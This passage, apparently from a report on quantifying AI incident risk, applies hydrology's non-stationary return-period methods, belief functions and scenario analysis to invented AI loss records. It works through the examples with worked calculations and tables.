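H(t) = 0.01 × (2^t − 1) / ln 2

The chance of no incident by then is e^(−H(t)). Each summary of the wait comes from these two expressions:

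- H(t) reaches 1 when 2^t = 1 + 100 × ln 2, or about 70.3, which happens after 6.1 years.
- The median wait is the time at which the chance of no incident falls to one half. This requires H(t) = ln 2 and gives 5.6 years.
- The mean wait is the area under the curve e^(−H(t)), or 5.4 years.
- H(5) is 0.447, so the chance of at least one incident within five years is 1 − e^(−0.447), or 36%.

| Quantity | Constant 1% a year | 1% a year, doubling yearly |
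|---|---|---|
| 1 divided by today's rate | 100 years | 100 years |
| Mean wait | 100 years | 5.4 years |
| Median wait | 69 years | 5.6 years |
| Time by which one event is expected | 100 years | 6.1 years |
| Chance of an event within 5 years | 5% | 36% |

In the earlier example of a doubling hazard, the rate jumped once a year and stayed level in between, which gave a five-year chance of 27%. That chance also depends on how the increase is spread over each year.

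Rootzén and Katz object to both generalisations of the return period. One defines it as the time by which the expected number of events is 1, but the chance of at least one event by then is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%, however the hazard changes. A dyke built to a level defined this way would be more likely than not to flood during the period, which is unacceptable if a flood would be catastrophic.

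The mean wait for an event depends on how the hazard changes after the period that matters to the decision. In an invented example, Rootzén and Katz assume that the location and scale parameters for the yearly highest water level at a dyke rise by 0.2% a year from 2015. A level of 11.5 metres then has a 5% chance of being exceeded between 2015 and 2064. The expected wait for a flood above that level is 251 years if the trend continues indefinitely and 788 years if it stops in 2064, although the risk to the dyke before 2064 is the same in both cases.

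With the doubling hazard, the mean wait depends even more on what happens after the first five years. It is 5.4 years if the doubling continues, 6.5 years if the rate levels off at 32% a year after year five, and 68 years if new safeguards return the rate to 1% a year at that point. The chance of an incident within the first five years is 36% in all three cases.

Rootzén and Katz therefore recommend stating a period and a probability. Their design life level is the size that the largest event in a given period has a stated chance, such as 5%, of exceeding. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies the yearly probabilities of staying below a level x and finds the x that makes the product 95%. For AI losses, the period could be the term of an insurance contract. In the invented record, the loss with a 5% chance of being exceeded within five years is about $2.2 billion if losses above the threshold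 continue at four a year, and about $13 billion if that rate doubles every year.

When a level is chosen for the whole period, the risk can still vary greatly from year to year. With the doubling hazard, the chance of a billion-dollar incident is 1.4% in the first year and 21% in the fifth. Rootzén and Katz propose a second measure, the minimax design life level, which limits the risk in the worst year. An insurer who must meet a capital requirement every year would need this second measure.

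Francesco Serinaldi, a hydrologist who criticises much non-stationary modelling, reached a similar recommendation in *Dismissing return periods!* (2015). He argued that people already misread return periods in the stationary case and that extending them to changing conditions causes further misunderstandings. He preferred the probability of an exceedance during a design life. Supporters and critics of trend models can therefore agree to report this probability even if they disagree about how to calculate it.

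### The doubling is an assumption

This arithmetic is not evidence that the hazard of severe AI incidents doubles every year. That assumption can't hold for long. It implies that billion-dollar incidents would occur about ten times a year after ten years, and more than 10,000 times a year after twenty.

Safeguards could cancel the increase entirely. If exposure doubles each year and better safeguards halve the number of severe incidents per unit of exposure each year, the hazard is

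(E_0 × 2^t) × (r_0 × 2^(−t)) = E_0 × r_0

If safeguards halve the rate per unit every year, the hazard stays at 1% a year, the chance of an incident within five years is 5% and the return period is 100 years again. If they cut the rate per unit by 30% a year instead, the hazard grows by 40% a year and the five-year chance is 12%. A safeguard that halves the rate only once delays the growth by a year, so the expected number of incidents would reach one after 7.1 years instead of 6.1.

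The shape of the curve is another assumption. Rootzén and Katz warn that different trends may be almost indistinguishable over the observed period and diverge later. For example, an S-shaped curve could pass through 1% a year today, like the doubling hazard, but level off at 10%. The two curves would have differed by about 11% or less in relative terms at every point in the past, which is far too little to detect in a short record of rare events. Five years from now, the doubling curve reaches 32% a year and the S-shaped curve 7.8%.

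### The dispute over stationarity in hydrology

Hydrologists have argued about these problems for almost two decades. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) observed that engineers throughout the developed world had designed water systems assuming that rivers vary within an unchanging range. They argued that human-caused climate change had made that assumption invalid. In *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, two critics of the phrase "Stationarity is dead", Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), counted 1,350 papers on Google Scholar that contained it by March 2014.

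Koutsoyiannis and Montanari accept that rivers change, but argue that stationarity is a property of models and that a stationary model can describe a changing world. Suppose a measurement is the sum of a slowly moving level and short-term noise. If the level follows a known function of time, the process is non-stationary. If the level wanders unpredictably, it is a random process too, and a stationary model with a wider spread may describe the measurement. They would use a non-stationary model only when someone can predict the change deterministically, which they think isn't possible for most future changes.

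An analyst of AI incidents could apply this by treating the growth rate as unknown. If the hazard is 1% a year today and is equally likely to halve every year, stay constant or double every year, the five-year chance of an incident is 1.4%, 4.9% or 36% respectively, which averages 14%. That average is almost three times the 4.9% for a constant hazard, so being unsure of the trend's direction does not justify using the constant-hazard figure.

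Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, focus on the uncertainty that comes with estimating a trend. They reworked three published examples of non-stationary flood analysis, from North Carolina, New Jersey and the Red River in North Dakota and Minnesota, and added confidence intervals. They argue that an analyst should identify a well-defined mechanism behind the change before using a trend model, because the model assumes that its formula will hold for the whole future design life. When the formula comes only from fitting the record, the choice of formula adds further uncertainty, and the model may predict extremes no better than a stationary one. In that case they would keep the stationary model and report its uncertainty properly.

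Allowing for a trend makes the estimated rate less precise, as the invented AI record shows. Assume that its 40 losses are spread roughly evenly over the ten years. With a constant rate, the 95% interval for λ extends by a factor of about 1.4 on either side of the estimate. If the analyst adds an exponential trend and uses it to predict the rate five years after the record ends, the factor is about three. This wider interval assumes that the exponential curve is correct, and it leaves out the uncertainty about ξ.

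Apparent trends can also arise by chance. In rivers, wet years tend to cluster, sometimes for decades. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* points to long instrumental and natural records in which local trends are everywhere but do not continue in one direction. Similarly, a type of AI fraud might spread for three years and then fade as banks adapt. Serinaldi, Kilsby and Lombardo (2018), in *Untenable nonstationarity*, conclude that a statistical trend test can't establish non-stationarity without a prior argument for why the process should change. Lins and Cohn (2011), in *Stationarity*, conclude from such difficulties that a simple model with well-understood flaws may be better than a sophisticated one that may not match reality.

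Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) accept much of this in their reply, *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*. They agree that extra parameters increase the variance of estimates and say they never proposed finding trends from river records alone. They want to combine those records with climate theory, models and expert opinion. But they warn that natural variation can also hide a real trend from planners. If theory gives good reason to expect a growing effect, the lack of a statistically significant trend is weak evidence that planners can ignore the effect.

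Milly and colleagues also point out that some critics would widen the uncertainty around future floods to allow for climate change. A distribution that is wider for the future than for the past changes over time, so these critics are using a non-stationary model themselves. The AI calculation with three possible growth rates is also non-stationary, because the average hazard rises with time. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to represent an uncertain change and how far to trust a fitted curve. Milly and colleagues say that hydrologists have yet to find a suitable successor to stationarity.

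### How well trend models predict

The two sides can test part of their disagreement by fitting models to earlier data and checking their predictions against later data. Luke, Vrugt and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, did this with 1,250 US records of yearly peak river flow, splitting each record in half. They compared three kinds of prediction. The stationary model used one unchanging distribution. The trend model let the distribution's parameters change over time and continued that change through the second half. The updated-stationary model used the trend to estimate the parameters at the end of the first half, then kept them at those values.

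Luke and colleagues found that the stationary predictions did best overall, and that continuing the trend was rarely the best choice. But where physical changes to the river basin, such as those from human activity, had affected the flows in the first half, the updated-stationary model did much better than both alternatives. Luke and colleagues recommend it for assessing current flood risk in such basins.

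This is the most direct evidence in the dispute, although it concerns rivers. The overall preference for stationary models is probably of little use to an AI insurer. Flood hazards usually change slowly compared with their natural variation, so ignoring the change adds little error. A hazard that grew 32-fold in five years would be very different. The altered basins are a closer parallel, because people have changed the system that produces the losses. Even there, the better prediction came from bringing the estimate up to date and then holding it constant. Such comparisons are also rare. *Simulation experiments comparing nonstationary design-flood adjustments based on observed annual peak flows* (2022) notes that few studies have rigorously compared methods when both the typical flood and its variability change.

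### Whether AI has a known mechanism

The critics accept trends with a known cause. *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal* (2015), a set of slides by Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, gives the example of a river basin with records of how its urban area grew. Paved ground sheds more water, so these records reduce uncertainty and justify a non-stationary model of the past. To predict future floods, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would still adjust the old observations to the expected conditions and then use a stationary model. Milly and colleagues likewise describe land use, dams and water withdrawals as changes that hydrologists understand relatively well, partly because they can check their methods on other basins.

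Exposure is the closest equivalent for AI. More use of the same systems for the same tasks creates more opportunities for incidents, and developers can measure use directly. An analyst can therefore adjust an old record for exposure without estimating a trend. Suppose the 40 losses above $10 million came from 100 billion agent-hours over ten years, of which 30 billion were in the last year. The rate is 0.4 losses per billion hours, so the current hazard is 12 losses a year, three times the simple average. This calculation avoids the objection that trend models add parameters. However, it needs good data on use, most of which companies hold privately, and it assumes that the loss rate per hour stayed constant.

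Capability and safeguards make that last assumption doubtful, but how they affect the hazard is much less clear. No established law converts a capability score into losses per agent-hour, and greater capability may raise the hazard in some kinds of use and lower it in others. Safeguards depend on decisions by developers, regulators and attackers, and often change in response to incidents. A severe incident could lead a company to withdraw a product, so the hazard after the first event may be much lower than the trend predicted. Analysts can include measures of capability and safeguards as covariates, but a coefficient estimated from a few dozen losses would be a poor basis for forecasting several years ahead.

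Hydrologists also use causal knowledge in other ways. *Doing flood frequency hydrology in a non-stationary climate* (2026), an article on the European Geosciences Union (EGU) blog, describes how they add information from historical floods, from similar basins with longer records and from how often each type of flood occurs. Separating AI incidents by cause would be similar to separating floods by type. Crashes per mile and frauds per account may each change in ways that an analyst can explain, even if their combined total has no simple trend. Published counts of AI incidents may still not reveal a trend in the hazard, because the chance that an incident is recorded also changes.

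The evidence therefore supports adjusting past losses to current exposure and re-estimating often, more than it supports extending a fitted trend. Leaving out future growth causes a larger error the longer the period a decision covers. If the hazard is 1% a year today and doubles every year, assuming a constant rate gives a one-year chance of 1.0% instead of the true 1.4%. An insurer who renews policies annually could cover that gap with a modest safety margin. Over five years, the constant rate gives 5% instead of 36%. A regulator planning that far ahead needs some estimate of how use and safeguards will develop, which could come from experts, for example, but not from past losses.

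## The case for combining records and expert judgement with belief functions

Past losses are evidence about the hazard as it was, while experts may know something about how the future will differ. Analysts usually combine the two with Bayesian methods, giving each uncertain quantity a probability distribution and updating it with the data. Thierry Denœux of the Université de Technologie de Compiègne and his colleagues argue that this can require more precision than the evidence supports. They instead use belief functions, which give each claim a lower and an upper degree of support. Arthur Dempster developed the idea for statistical inference in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in 1976.

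### Why a single distribution can be too precise

Denœux (2012), in *Combining statistical and subjective evidence*, illustrates the problem with a paradox from Richard von Mises. Someone mixes wine with water in a glass, using at most three times as much of either liquid as of the other. The wine-to-water ratio therefore lies somewhere from 1/3 to 3. If every ratio in that range is equally likely, the chance that it is 2 or less is 5/8. But the ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/3 and 3. If every value of that ratio is equally likely instead, the chance of the same event becomes 15/16, with no new information about the glass.

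Return periods have the same problem. Suppose an expert says only that the return period of a billion-dollar AI incident is between 10 and 100 years. If the analyst treats every return period in that range as equally likely, the chance that it is 20 years or less is 11%. The same statement puts the hazard rate between 0.01 and 0.1 a year, and if the analyst instead treats every rate in that range as equally likely, the chance is 56%.

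Denœux would record only the expert's statement that the value lies in the interval. The claim "20 years or less" then has a lower degree of support of 0 and an upper degree of 1, whichever scale the analyst uses. A Bayesian could do something similar by trying several distributions and reporting the range of answers. Denœux also argues that interval methods alone can't use statistical data, so an analyst with both kinds of evidence needs a theory that includes intervals and probabilities as special cases.

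### Mass, belief and plausibility

*Belief functions* (Denœux, 2013) introduces the theory with a murder and three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness saw the murderer leave and could tell only that it was a man. The witness is drunk 20% of the time, and his testimony is then worthless. So with probability 0.8 the testimony narrows the suspects to Peter and John, and with probability 0.2 it leaves all three as suspects.

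A mass function describes this evidence by dividing a total of 1 among sets of possible answers. Here it assigns 0.8 to {Peter, John} and 0.2 to {Peter, John, Mary}. An ordinary probability distribution would have to divide the 0.8 between Peter and John, although the witness gave no reason to favour either.

Belief and plausibility follow from the masses:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that lie entirely inside A

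Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A

Belief in a claim is the probability that the evidence implies it. Plausibility is the probability that the evidence is consistent with it, which equals 1 minus the belief in the opposite claim. The claim that Peter did it has belief 0 and plausibility 1, because the testimony neither implies that he did it nor rules him out. The claim that Mary did it has belief 0 and plausibility 0.2.

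Some researchers disagree about how to read these numbers. Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, notes that every belief function is mathematically the lower limit of a set of probability distributions, which is why some treat the theory as a branch of robust statistics. Denœux insists that the masses describe the reliability and meaning of a piece of evidence, and that the theory does not represent uncertainty by sets of distributions. On his reading, a belief of 0.12 means there is a 12% chance that the evidence proves the claim, not that the claim's true probability is at least 12%.

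### Unreliable sources and Dempster's rule

The drunk witness is an example of discounting. To discount a source that is reliable with probability 0.8, the analyst multiplies each of its masses by 0.8 and moves the remaining 0.2 to the set of all possible answers. This lowers belief in the claims the source supported and raises the plausibility of those it opposed. The analyst only has to assume that an unreliable source may be uninformative, not that it is wrong.

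Dempster's rule combines independent pieces of evidence. In Denœux's example, the police also find a blond hair, which points to John or Mary if someone cleaned the room before the crime. The probability of that is 0.6, so the hair gives mass 0.6 to {John, Mary} and 0.4 to all three suspects. The rule multiplies the masses of every pair of sets, one from each source, and assigns the product to the suspects the two sets have in common:

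- {Peter, John} and {John, Mary} have only John in common: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- {Peter, John} and all three suspects leave {Peter, John}: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- all three suspects and {John, Mary} leave {John, Mary}: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- all three suspects from both sources leave all three: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

| Claim | Belief, witness only | Plausibility, witness only | Belief, both sources | Plausibility, both sources |
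|---|---|---|---|---|
| John did it | 0 | 1 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Peter did it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mary did it | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Sometimes two sets have nothing in common. If the hair had pointed to Mary alone, the pair {Peter, John} and {Mary} would have had a product of 0.48 and no suspect to receive it. Dempster's rule discards such products and divides the others by what remains, here 0.52, so that they add up to 1 again. The discarded share, K, measures the conflict between the sources. In general,

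m(A) = [the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs whose overlap is A] / (1 − K)

The rule requires independent evidence. Two AI incident databases that draw on the same news stories are not independent, so combining them with it would count those stories twice.

Rates and losses can take any value in a range, so the sets become intervals. The endpoints of a random interval [U, V] follow a known probability distribution. Belief in a claim such as "the rate is above 0.1" is the probability that the whole interval lies above 0.1, and the claim's plausibility is the probability that at least part of the interval does.

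### Turning a record into a belief function

An expert's range can be used directly as an interval, but using a list of past losses first requires a statistical model with unknown parameters, such as a Poisson process. The likelihood L(θ) is the probability of the observed data if the parameter has the value θ.

Denœux (2015), in *Statistical estimation and prediction using belief functions*, sets three requirements for a belief function based on such data. It should depend on the data only through the likelihood. If someone does have a probability distribution for θ from before the data, combining the two by Dempster's rule should give the standard Bayesian answer. Among the belief functions that meet both conditions, the analyst should choose the one that commits to the least. Only one solution remains, and Shafer had already proposed it in 1976:

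pl(θ) = L(θ) / L(θ̂)

Here θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate, so the plausibility of a single value is its relative likelihood. The best-fitting value has plausibility 1, and a value that makes the data half as probable has plausibility 0.5. For a claim that covers many values, such as "the rate is above 0.1", the plausibility is that of the most plausible value it covers.

This curve defines a random interval containing every θ whose plausibility is at least ω, where ω is a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. The intervals are nested, with higher values of ω giving shorter intervals around the best estimate.

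An analyst usually cares about one quantity, such as the 100-year loss, but the model has two or three parameters. As in the threshold method, the analyst can remove the other parameters by profiling, which gives each candidate 100-year loss the highest likelihood the model can reach with that loss. In large samples, a 95% confidence interval for one quantity contains the values with plausibility above about 0.15. The degree of belief that the true value lies in that interval is only about 0.85, so an analyst should not read degrees of belief as confidence levels.

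Dempster's original method gives different numbers from the likelihood-based method. Suppose one of the ten years on record had a severe incident, and let θ be the yearly chance of having one. The likelihood-based method gives the claim "θ is above 0.1" belief 0 and plausibility 1, because the best estimate is exactly 0.1. Dempster's method gives it belief 0.35 and plausibility 0.74. The range is narrower because Dempster's method assumes a particular hidden random mechanism generated the data. Denœux objects that several mechanisms fit the same statistical model and nobody can observe which is right. Dempster's method is also difficult to compute for all but simple models.

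### The 100-year sea level at Le Havre

*Combining statistical and expert evidence using belief functions* (Ben Abdallah, Mouhous-Voyneau and Denœux, 2014) applies the method to a return level that will change. It estimates the 100-year sea level at a coastal site at the end of this century from past measurements and projections of mean sea-level rise. Ben Abdallah's doctoral thesis, *Modelling sea-level rise uncertainties for coastal defence adaptation using belief functions* (2014), gives the details for Le Havre, a port in north-western France.

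The record consists of hourly measurements from 1994 to 2009, which supply 15 yearly maxima. Ben Abdallah fitted a Gumbel distribution, which fixes ξ at zero. Maximum likelihood gave a location μ of 853.4 cm and a scale σ of 12.07 cm. The 100-year level is

z₁₀₀ = μ − σ × ln(−ln 0.99) = μ + 4.60σ

or about 9.09 metres above the port's reference level.

Ben Abdallah obtained a belief function for z₁₀₀ by rewriting the likelihood in terms of z₁₀₀ and μ, then profiling out μ. The resulting plausibility curve peaks at 9.09 metres. With these estimates, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 13 cm.

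This uncertainty is small for a 100-year level based on 15 years of data, partly because the Gumbel distribution fixes the shape parameter ξ at zero. That leaves out the uncertainty that matters most far into the tail. Ben Abdallah had a reason not to estimate ξ, and the thesis cites a simulation in which 15 values drawn from a distribution with a shape parameter of 0.2 produced an estimate of 2.48. Ben Abdallah uses this to argue for likelihood-based belief functions over maximum likelihood. A belief function uses the same likelihood and would also peak at 2.48, but it has the advantage of keeping the other values that fit nearly as well.

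The expert judgement came from published projections, not interviews. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a range of 0.18 to 0.79 metres for sea-level rise by the end of the century. A statistical model by Stefan Rahmstorf gave 0.5 to 1.4 metres, and a study of the physical limits on melting ice put the ceiling at 2 metres. Ben Abdallah assigned full plausibility to 0.5 to 0.79 metres, where the first two ranges overlap, and none to values outside 0 to 2 metres. In the simplest version, plausibility rises linearly between 0 and 0.5 metres and falls linearly between 0.79 and 2 metres.

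Ben Abdallah assumed that storms and tides would behave as before, so a higher mean sea level simply adds to the 100-year level:

future z₁₀₀ = present z₁₀₀ + sea-level rise

The calculation adds random intervals:

1. Draw a number between 0 and 1 and find the interval of present 100-year levels with at least that plausibility. Suppose it is 9.0 to 9.2 metres.
2. Draw another number independently and find the corresponding interval for the rise. A draw of 0.5 gives 0.25 to 1.40 metres.
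3. Add the lower ends and the upper ends, which gives 9.25 to 10.60 metres.
4. Repeat many times. Belief that the future level is at most x is the share of intervals that lie entirely at or below x. Plausibility is the share that lie at least partly at or below x.

The thesis graphs the resulting lower and upper distributions. A simplified calculation reproduces their general shape by holding the present level at 9.09 metres and using the straight-line version for the rise.

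| Claim about the future 100-year level | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| At most 9.30 m | 0 | 0.42 |
| At most 9.88 m | 0 | 1 |
| At most 10.49 m | 0.50 | 1 |
| At most 11.00 m | 0.93 | 1 |

Uncertainty about the present level would widen the gap between the two columns, but the table still shows how the method differs from picking a scenario. The 9.88-metre row adds the top of the IPCC range to today's level. An engineer who built to that height would be building to an entirely plausible level, but with no positive support for the claim that it is high enough.

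The numbers also depend on how the analyst encodes the projections. Ben Abdallah tried curved lines as well as straight ones. In the simplified calculation, the curved lines change the belief for 10.49 metres from 0.50 to 0.30 or 0.75, and nothing in the published projections favours one shape over another. For all three shapes, the uncertain sea-level rise contributed far more to the final uncertainty than the statistical fit did.

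Ben Abdallah also estimated how much higher a typical dyke would need to be to keep its present protection against waves washing over the top. The answer ranged from 0 to 3.8 metres, with 0.9 to 1.5 metres the most plausible. Another calculation gave a best estimate of 100 years for the return period of 5.2-metre waves combined with a 1.11-metre storm surge. The range was 70 to 180 years after allowing for uncertainty about how strongly waves and surges occur together.

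### One severe incident in ten years

No published study appears to have used belief functions to estimate how often AI incidents occur. The closest work is *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The brief argues that analysts and decision-makers need alternatives to probability for handling the uncertainty in AI risk, and it shows how to calculate belief and plausibility for expert assessments. It attributes the gap between belief and plausibility to ignorance. Estimating an incident rate would also require a record of incidents, so the following example is invented.

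Suppose a ten-year record contains one severe incident. If incidents follow a Poisson process with a rate of λ a year, the probability of exactly one in ten years is 10λ × e^(−10λ). This is highest at λ = 0.1, where it equals e^(−1). Dividing by that maximum gives

pl(λ) = 10λ × e^(1 − 10λ)

A rate of 0.05 incidents a year has plausibility 0.82, 0.2 has 0.74, and 0.5 has 0.09. A wide range of rates is consistent with the record, but one incident a year is very implausible, at about 0.001.

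Experts then judge the ratio of next year's rate to the average rate over the record. They put mass 0.7 on a ratio between 2 and 5, and mass 0.3 on a ratio between 1 and 20. Growth in use multiplies the rate, so the analyst multiplies intervals here instead of adding them. For example, a draw of 0.5 gives the interval 0.023 to 0.268 for the past rate. Next year's rate is then 0.046 to 1.34 under the experts' narrower range, and 0.023 to 5.4 under the wider one.

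The belief that next year's rate exceeds 0.1 is the probability that the entire interval for that rate lies above 0.1. With the narrower range, this requires the entire interval for the past rate to lie above 0.05, which happens when the draw is above 0.82, or about 17.6% of the time. With the wider range, it never happens, because the interval for the past rate always includes 0.1 and the rate might not grow. The belief is therefore 0.7 × 0.176, or 0.12. The plausibility is 1, because the upper end of the interval for next year's rate always exceeds 0.1.

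The belief that the rate is above 1 is 0 because no interval lies entirely above 1. With the narrower range, an interval reaches above 1 when it includes past rates above 0.2, which happens 74% of the time. With the wider range, every interval reaches above 1. The plausibility is therefore 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3, or about 0.82.

| Next year's rate exceeds | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a year | 0.69 | 1 |
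| 0.1 a year | 0.12 | 1 |
| 1 a year | 0 | 0.82 |
| 5 a year | 0 | 0.17 |
| 10 a year | 0 | 0.03 |

A belief of 0.12 and a plausibility of 1 for a rate above 0.1 a year mean that there is little evidence for such a rate and none against it. This would satisfy neither a regulator who requires proof of danger before acting nor one who requires a developer to show that the rate is 0.1 or less, since belief in that claim is 0. For a rate above 1, belief is 0 and plausibility is 0.82. No evidence supports a rate that high, but the evidence against it is weak, with a belief of only 0.18 that the rate is 1 or less. A single probability for a rate above 1, say 40%, would not show whether it rested on evidence this weak or on a long record.

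The method also shows that a longer record would help more than a narrower expert judgement. If the experts dropped the wider range and put all their mass on 2 to 5 times, the belief for a rate above 0.1 would rise only from 0.12 to 0.18, and the plausibility for a rate above 1 would fall from 0.82 to 0.74. If they kept their original judgement but the record contained ten incidents in 100 comparable years, which gives the same best estimate, the belief would rise to 0.60 and the plausibility would fall to 0.33. The record is therefore the main source of uncertainty here, whereas at Le Havre it was the projections, but nobody can obtain 100 comparable years of AI use.

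An analyst who doubts the experts can discount their judgement. With a 20% chance that it is worthless, the masses become 0.56 and 0.24, and the remaining 0.2 goes to the set of all possible changes in the rate. The belief that the rate is above 0.1 then falls to 0.10, and the plausibility that it is above 1 rises to 0.85.

### Making decisions with two numbers

A premium or a safety budget is a single figure, so the decision-maker needs a rule for using the pair. The standard approach is to average the lowest value in each interval over all the draws to get a lower expected value, and do the same with the highest values to get an upper one. In the example, the expected number of severe incidents next year is between 0.048 and 2.85, a factor of about 60.

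Suppose each incident costs $1 billion, and a safeguard that costs $200 million a year would halve the rate. Without it, the expected cost is between $48 million and $2.85 billion. With it, the cost is between $224 million and $1.63 billion, including the safeguard itself. Denœux lists several possible rules:

- The pessimistic rule compares the worst expected values and favours the safeguard, because $1.63 billion is less than $2.85 billion.
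- The optimistic rule compares the best ones and rejects it, because $224 million is more than $48 million.
- The conservative rule prefers one option only if its worst expected value is at least as good as the other's best. It gives no answer here because the ranges overlap.
- The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best values. It favours the safeguard whenever the weight on the worst exceeds about 0.13.

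So only a very optimistic decision-maker would reject the safeguard. But the evidence does not determine the weight, so two regulators with identical belief functions can reasonably make different choices.

Some decision theorists regard this as a defect because they think a rational person should act as though every event had one probability. Denœux responds with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black is consistent with both preferences. The pessimistic rule is consistent with both because it compares the lowest possible chances of winning, which are one third for red and zero for black, and two thirds for "black or yellow" and one third for "red or yellow".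 The experiment shows that many people choose as the rule describes. Denœux relies on a theorem by Itzhak Gilboa to argue that such choices can be rational. The theorem derives rules of this kind from weaker assumptions than the usual ones.

### Developments since 2014

The Le Havre study estimated a return level, and the AI example estimates a rate. A regulator may prefer to know whether an incident will happen next year, which also depends on chance. Predictive belief functions account for this chance as well as the uncertainty about the parameter. Denœux writes the future observation as a function of the unknown parameter and a random number w between 0 and 1 with a known distribution. He then combines this function and the distribution of w with the likelihood-based belief function for the parameter. If the parameter were known exactly, belief and plausibility would both equal the ordinary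 probability.

In the AI example, at least one incident occurs next year if w is below 1 − e^(−rate), which is the chance of at least one incident at that rate. Averaging this chance over the lower ends of all the intervals gives a belief of 0.05 that a severe incident will occur next year, and averaging it over the upper ends gives a plausibility of 0.81. Both numbers describe how likely an event is within a set period, as does the probability of an exceedance during a design life, the measure that hydrologists on both sides of the stationarity dispute could accept.

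Random fuzzy sets address a flaw in the original theory, where the result can depend on whether the analyst splits the record. Suppose only two hazard rates are possible, a low one and a high one. The first half of a record makes the high rate half as likely as the low one, and the second half makes the low rate half as likely as the high one. The whole record favours neither, so its likelihood-based belief function gives each rate belief 0 and plausibility 1. But if the analyst builds a belief function for each half and combines them by Dempster's rule, each rate gets belief 1/3 and plausibility 2/3.

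Denœux (2020), in *Belief functions induced by random fuzzy sets*, reports that Shafer abandoned his proposal because of this inconsistency. The paper removes the inconsistency by treating the relative likelihood as a fuzzy set, to which each value belongs to a degree between 0 and 1. To combine two independent samples, the analyst multiplies each value's two degrees and rescales the products so that the highest is 1. In the example, both rates get 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which rescales to 1, the same as for the whole record. The new framework still gives the Bayesian answer when a prior distribution is available.

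The Le Havre calculation and the AI example avoid this flaw because each uses one likelihood for one record and combines it with evidence about a different quantity. The flaw would affect a regulator who used Dempster's rule to add a new belief function for each year's incidents, since the result would differ from refitting the model to the whole record.

Other extensions deal with imperfect data. Cuzzolin describes a belief likelihood function that accepts sets as observations and gives a lower and an upper likelihood. If one database entry was clearly severe and another may have been, an analyst could enter the count as "one or two". Cuzzolin also reports Denœux's argument that the likelihood-based method can handle observations only partly relevant to the population of interest. Incidents from 2016 are an example, since they involved systems very different from today's. However, someone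 would still have to judge how relevant they are, and any error in that judgement would carry over into the belief function.

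## The case for scenarios and causal models over past frequencies

Fitted tails, trend models and belief functions all start from past incidents. Some analysts think this is the wrong place to start for the worst AI incidents, which may have causes that no past incident shares.

The tail fitted to the invented record of 40 losses above $10 million in ten years gives a loss of $20 billion a return period of about 1,500 years. If AI can also cause a loss that large in an unrelated way, such as an attack on a power grid, and this happens once every 50 years on average, the true return period is about 48 years. But a ten-year record has an 82% chance of containing no such attack, and in that case the 40 losses carry no information about it.

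The kinds of harm on record are already changing. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from a refund policy that a chatbot invented in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. They also point to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. By contrast, RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominates the incidents it examined and intellectual property dominates the lawsuits. Even a long record of copyright disputes would not help an insurer estimate how often automated attacks will shut down hospitals.

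Businesses already worry about AI more than their claims would justify. In an Allianz study reported by IT-Online, AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, yet it rose from tenth to second place in the Allianz Risk Barometer for 2026. This worry means that many people already judge AI risk by scenarios, though it is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely.

### Dark speculation

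Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to quantify the risk of catastrophes that have not happened. They divide catastrophic events into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Drug regulators rarely face the last group. A new drug may damage the liver, for example, but doctors know how to recognize liver damage and test for it. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI, so nobody can assign a probability to every possible failure.

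Supporters of scenarios and causal models also warn of what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to treat the worst event on record as the worst possible. Extreme-value methods avoid the simplest version of this mistake, but they still assume that larger losses will come from the same process as smaller ones.

The proposal works in rounds:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes a detailed scenario. It sets out a chain of events, who or what acts at each step, and ideally a step at which a different action would have prevented the disaster.
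2. Underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers, estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that have really occurred.
4. The agency adds the two sets of estimates together, publishes the scenario with the new total, and begins another.

Each round moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. The agency continues as long as it expects the next scenario to be worth more than it costs. This rule requires a stable expectation of what the next scenario will reveal, but Carpenter and colleagues admit that one may not exist.

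Under this proposal, the scenario writers and the underwriters work separately. A writer's job is to produce frightening stories, and a vivid one could lead a regulator to ban a technology over a very unlikely event. Underwriters who had no part in writing the story may find it easier to give it a low probability. This depends on the model's assumption that underwriters are more sceptical about more extreme scenarios. If they are as frightened as the writers, the process could make an overreaction more likely.

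### The terrorism precedent

Insurers already carry out part of this procedure under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires them to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. One scenario describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. It gives the date, time, bomb size, wind direction and the neighbourhoods the dust would reach. Insurers then estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

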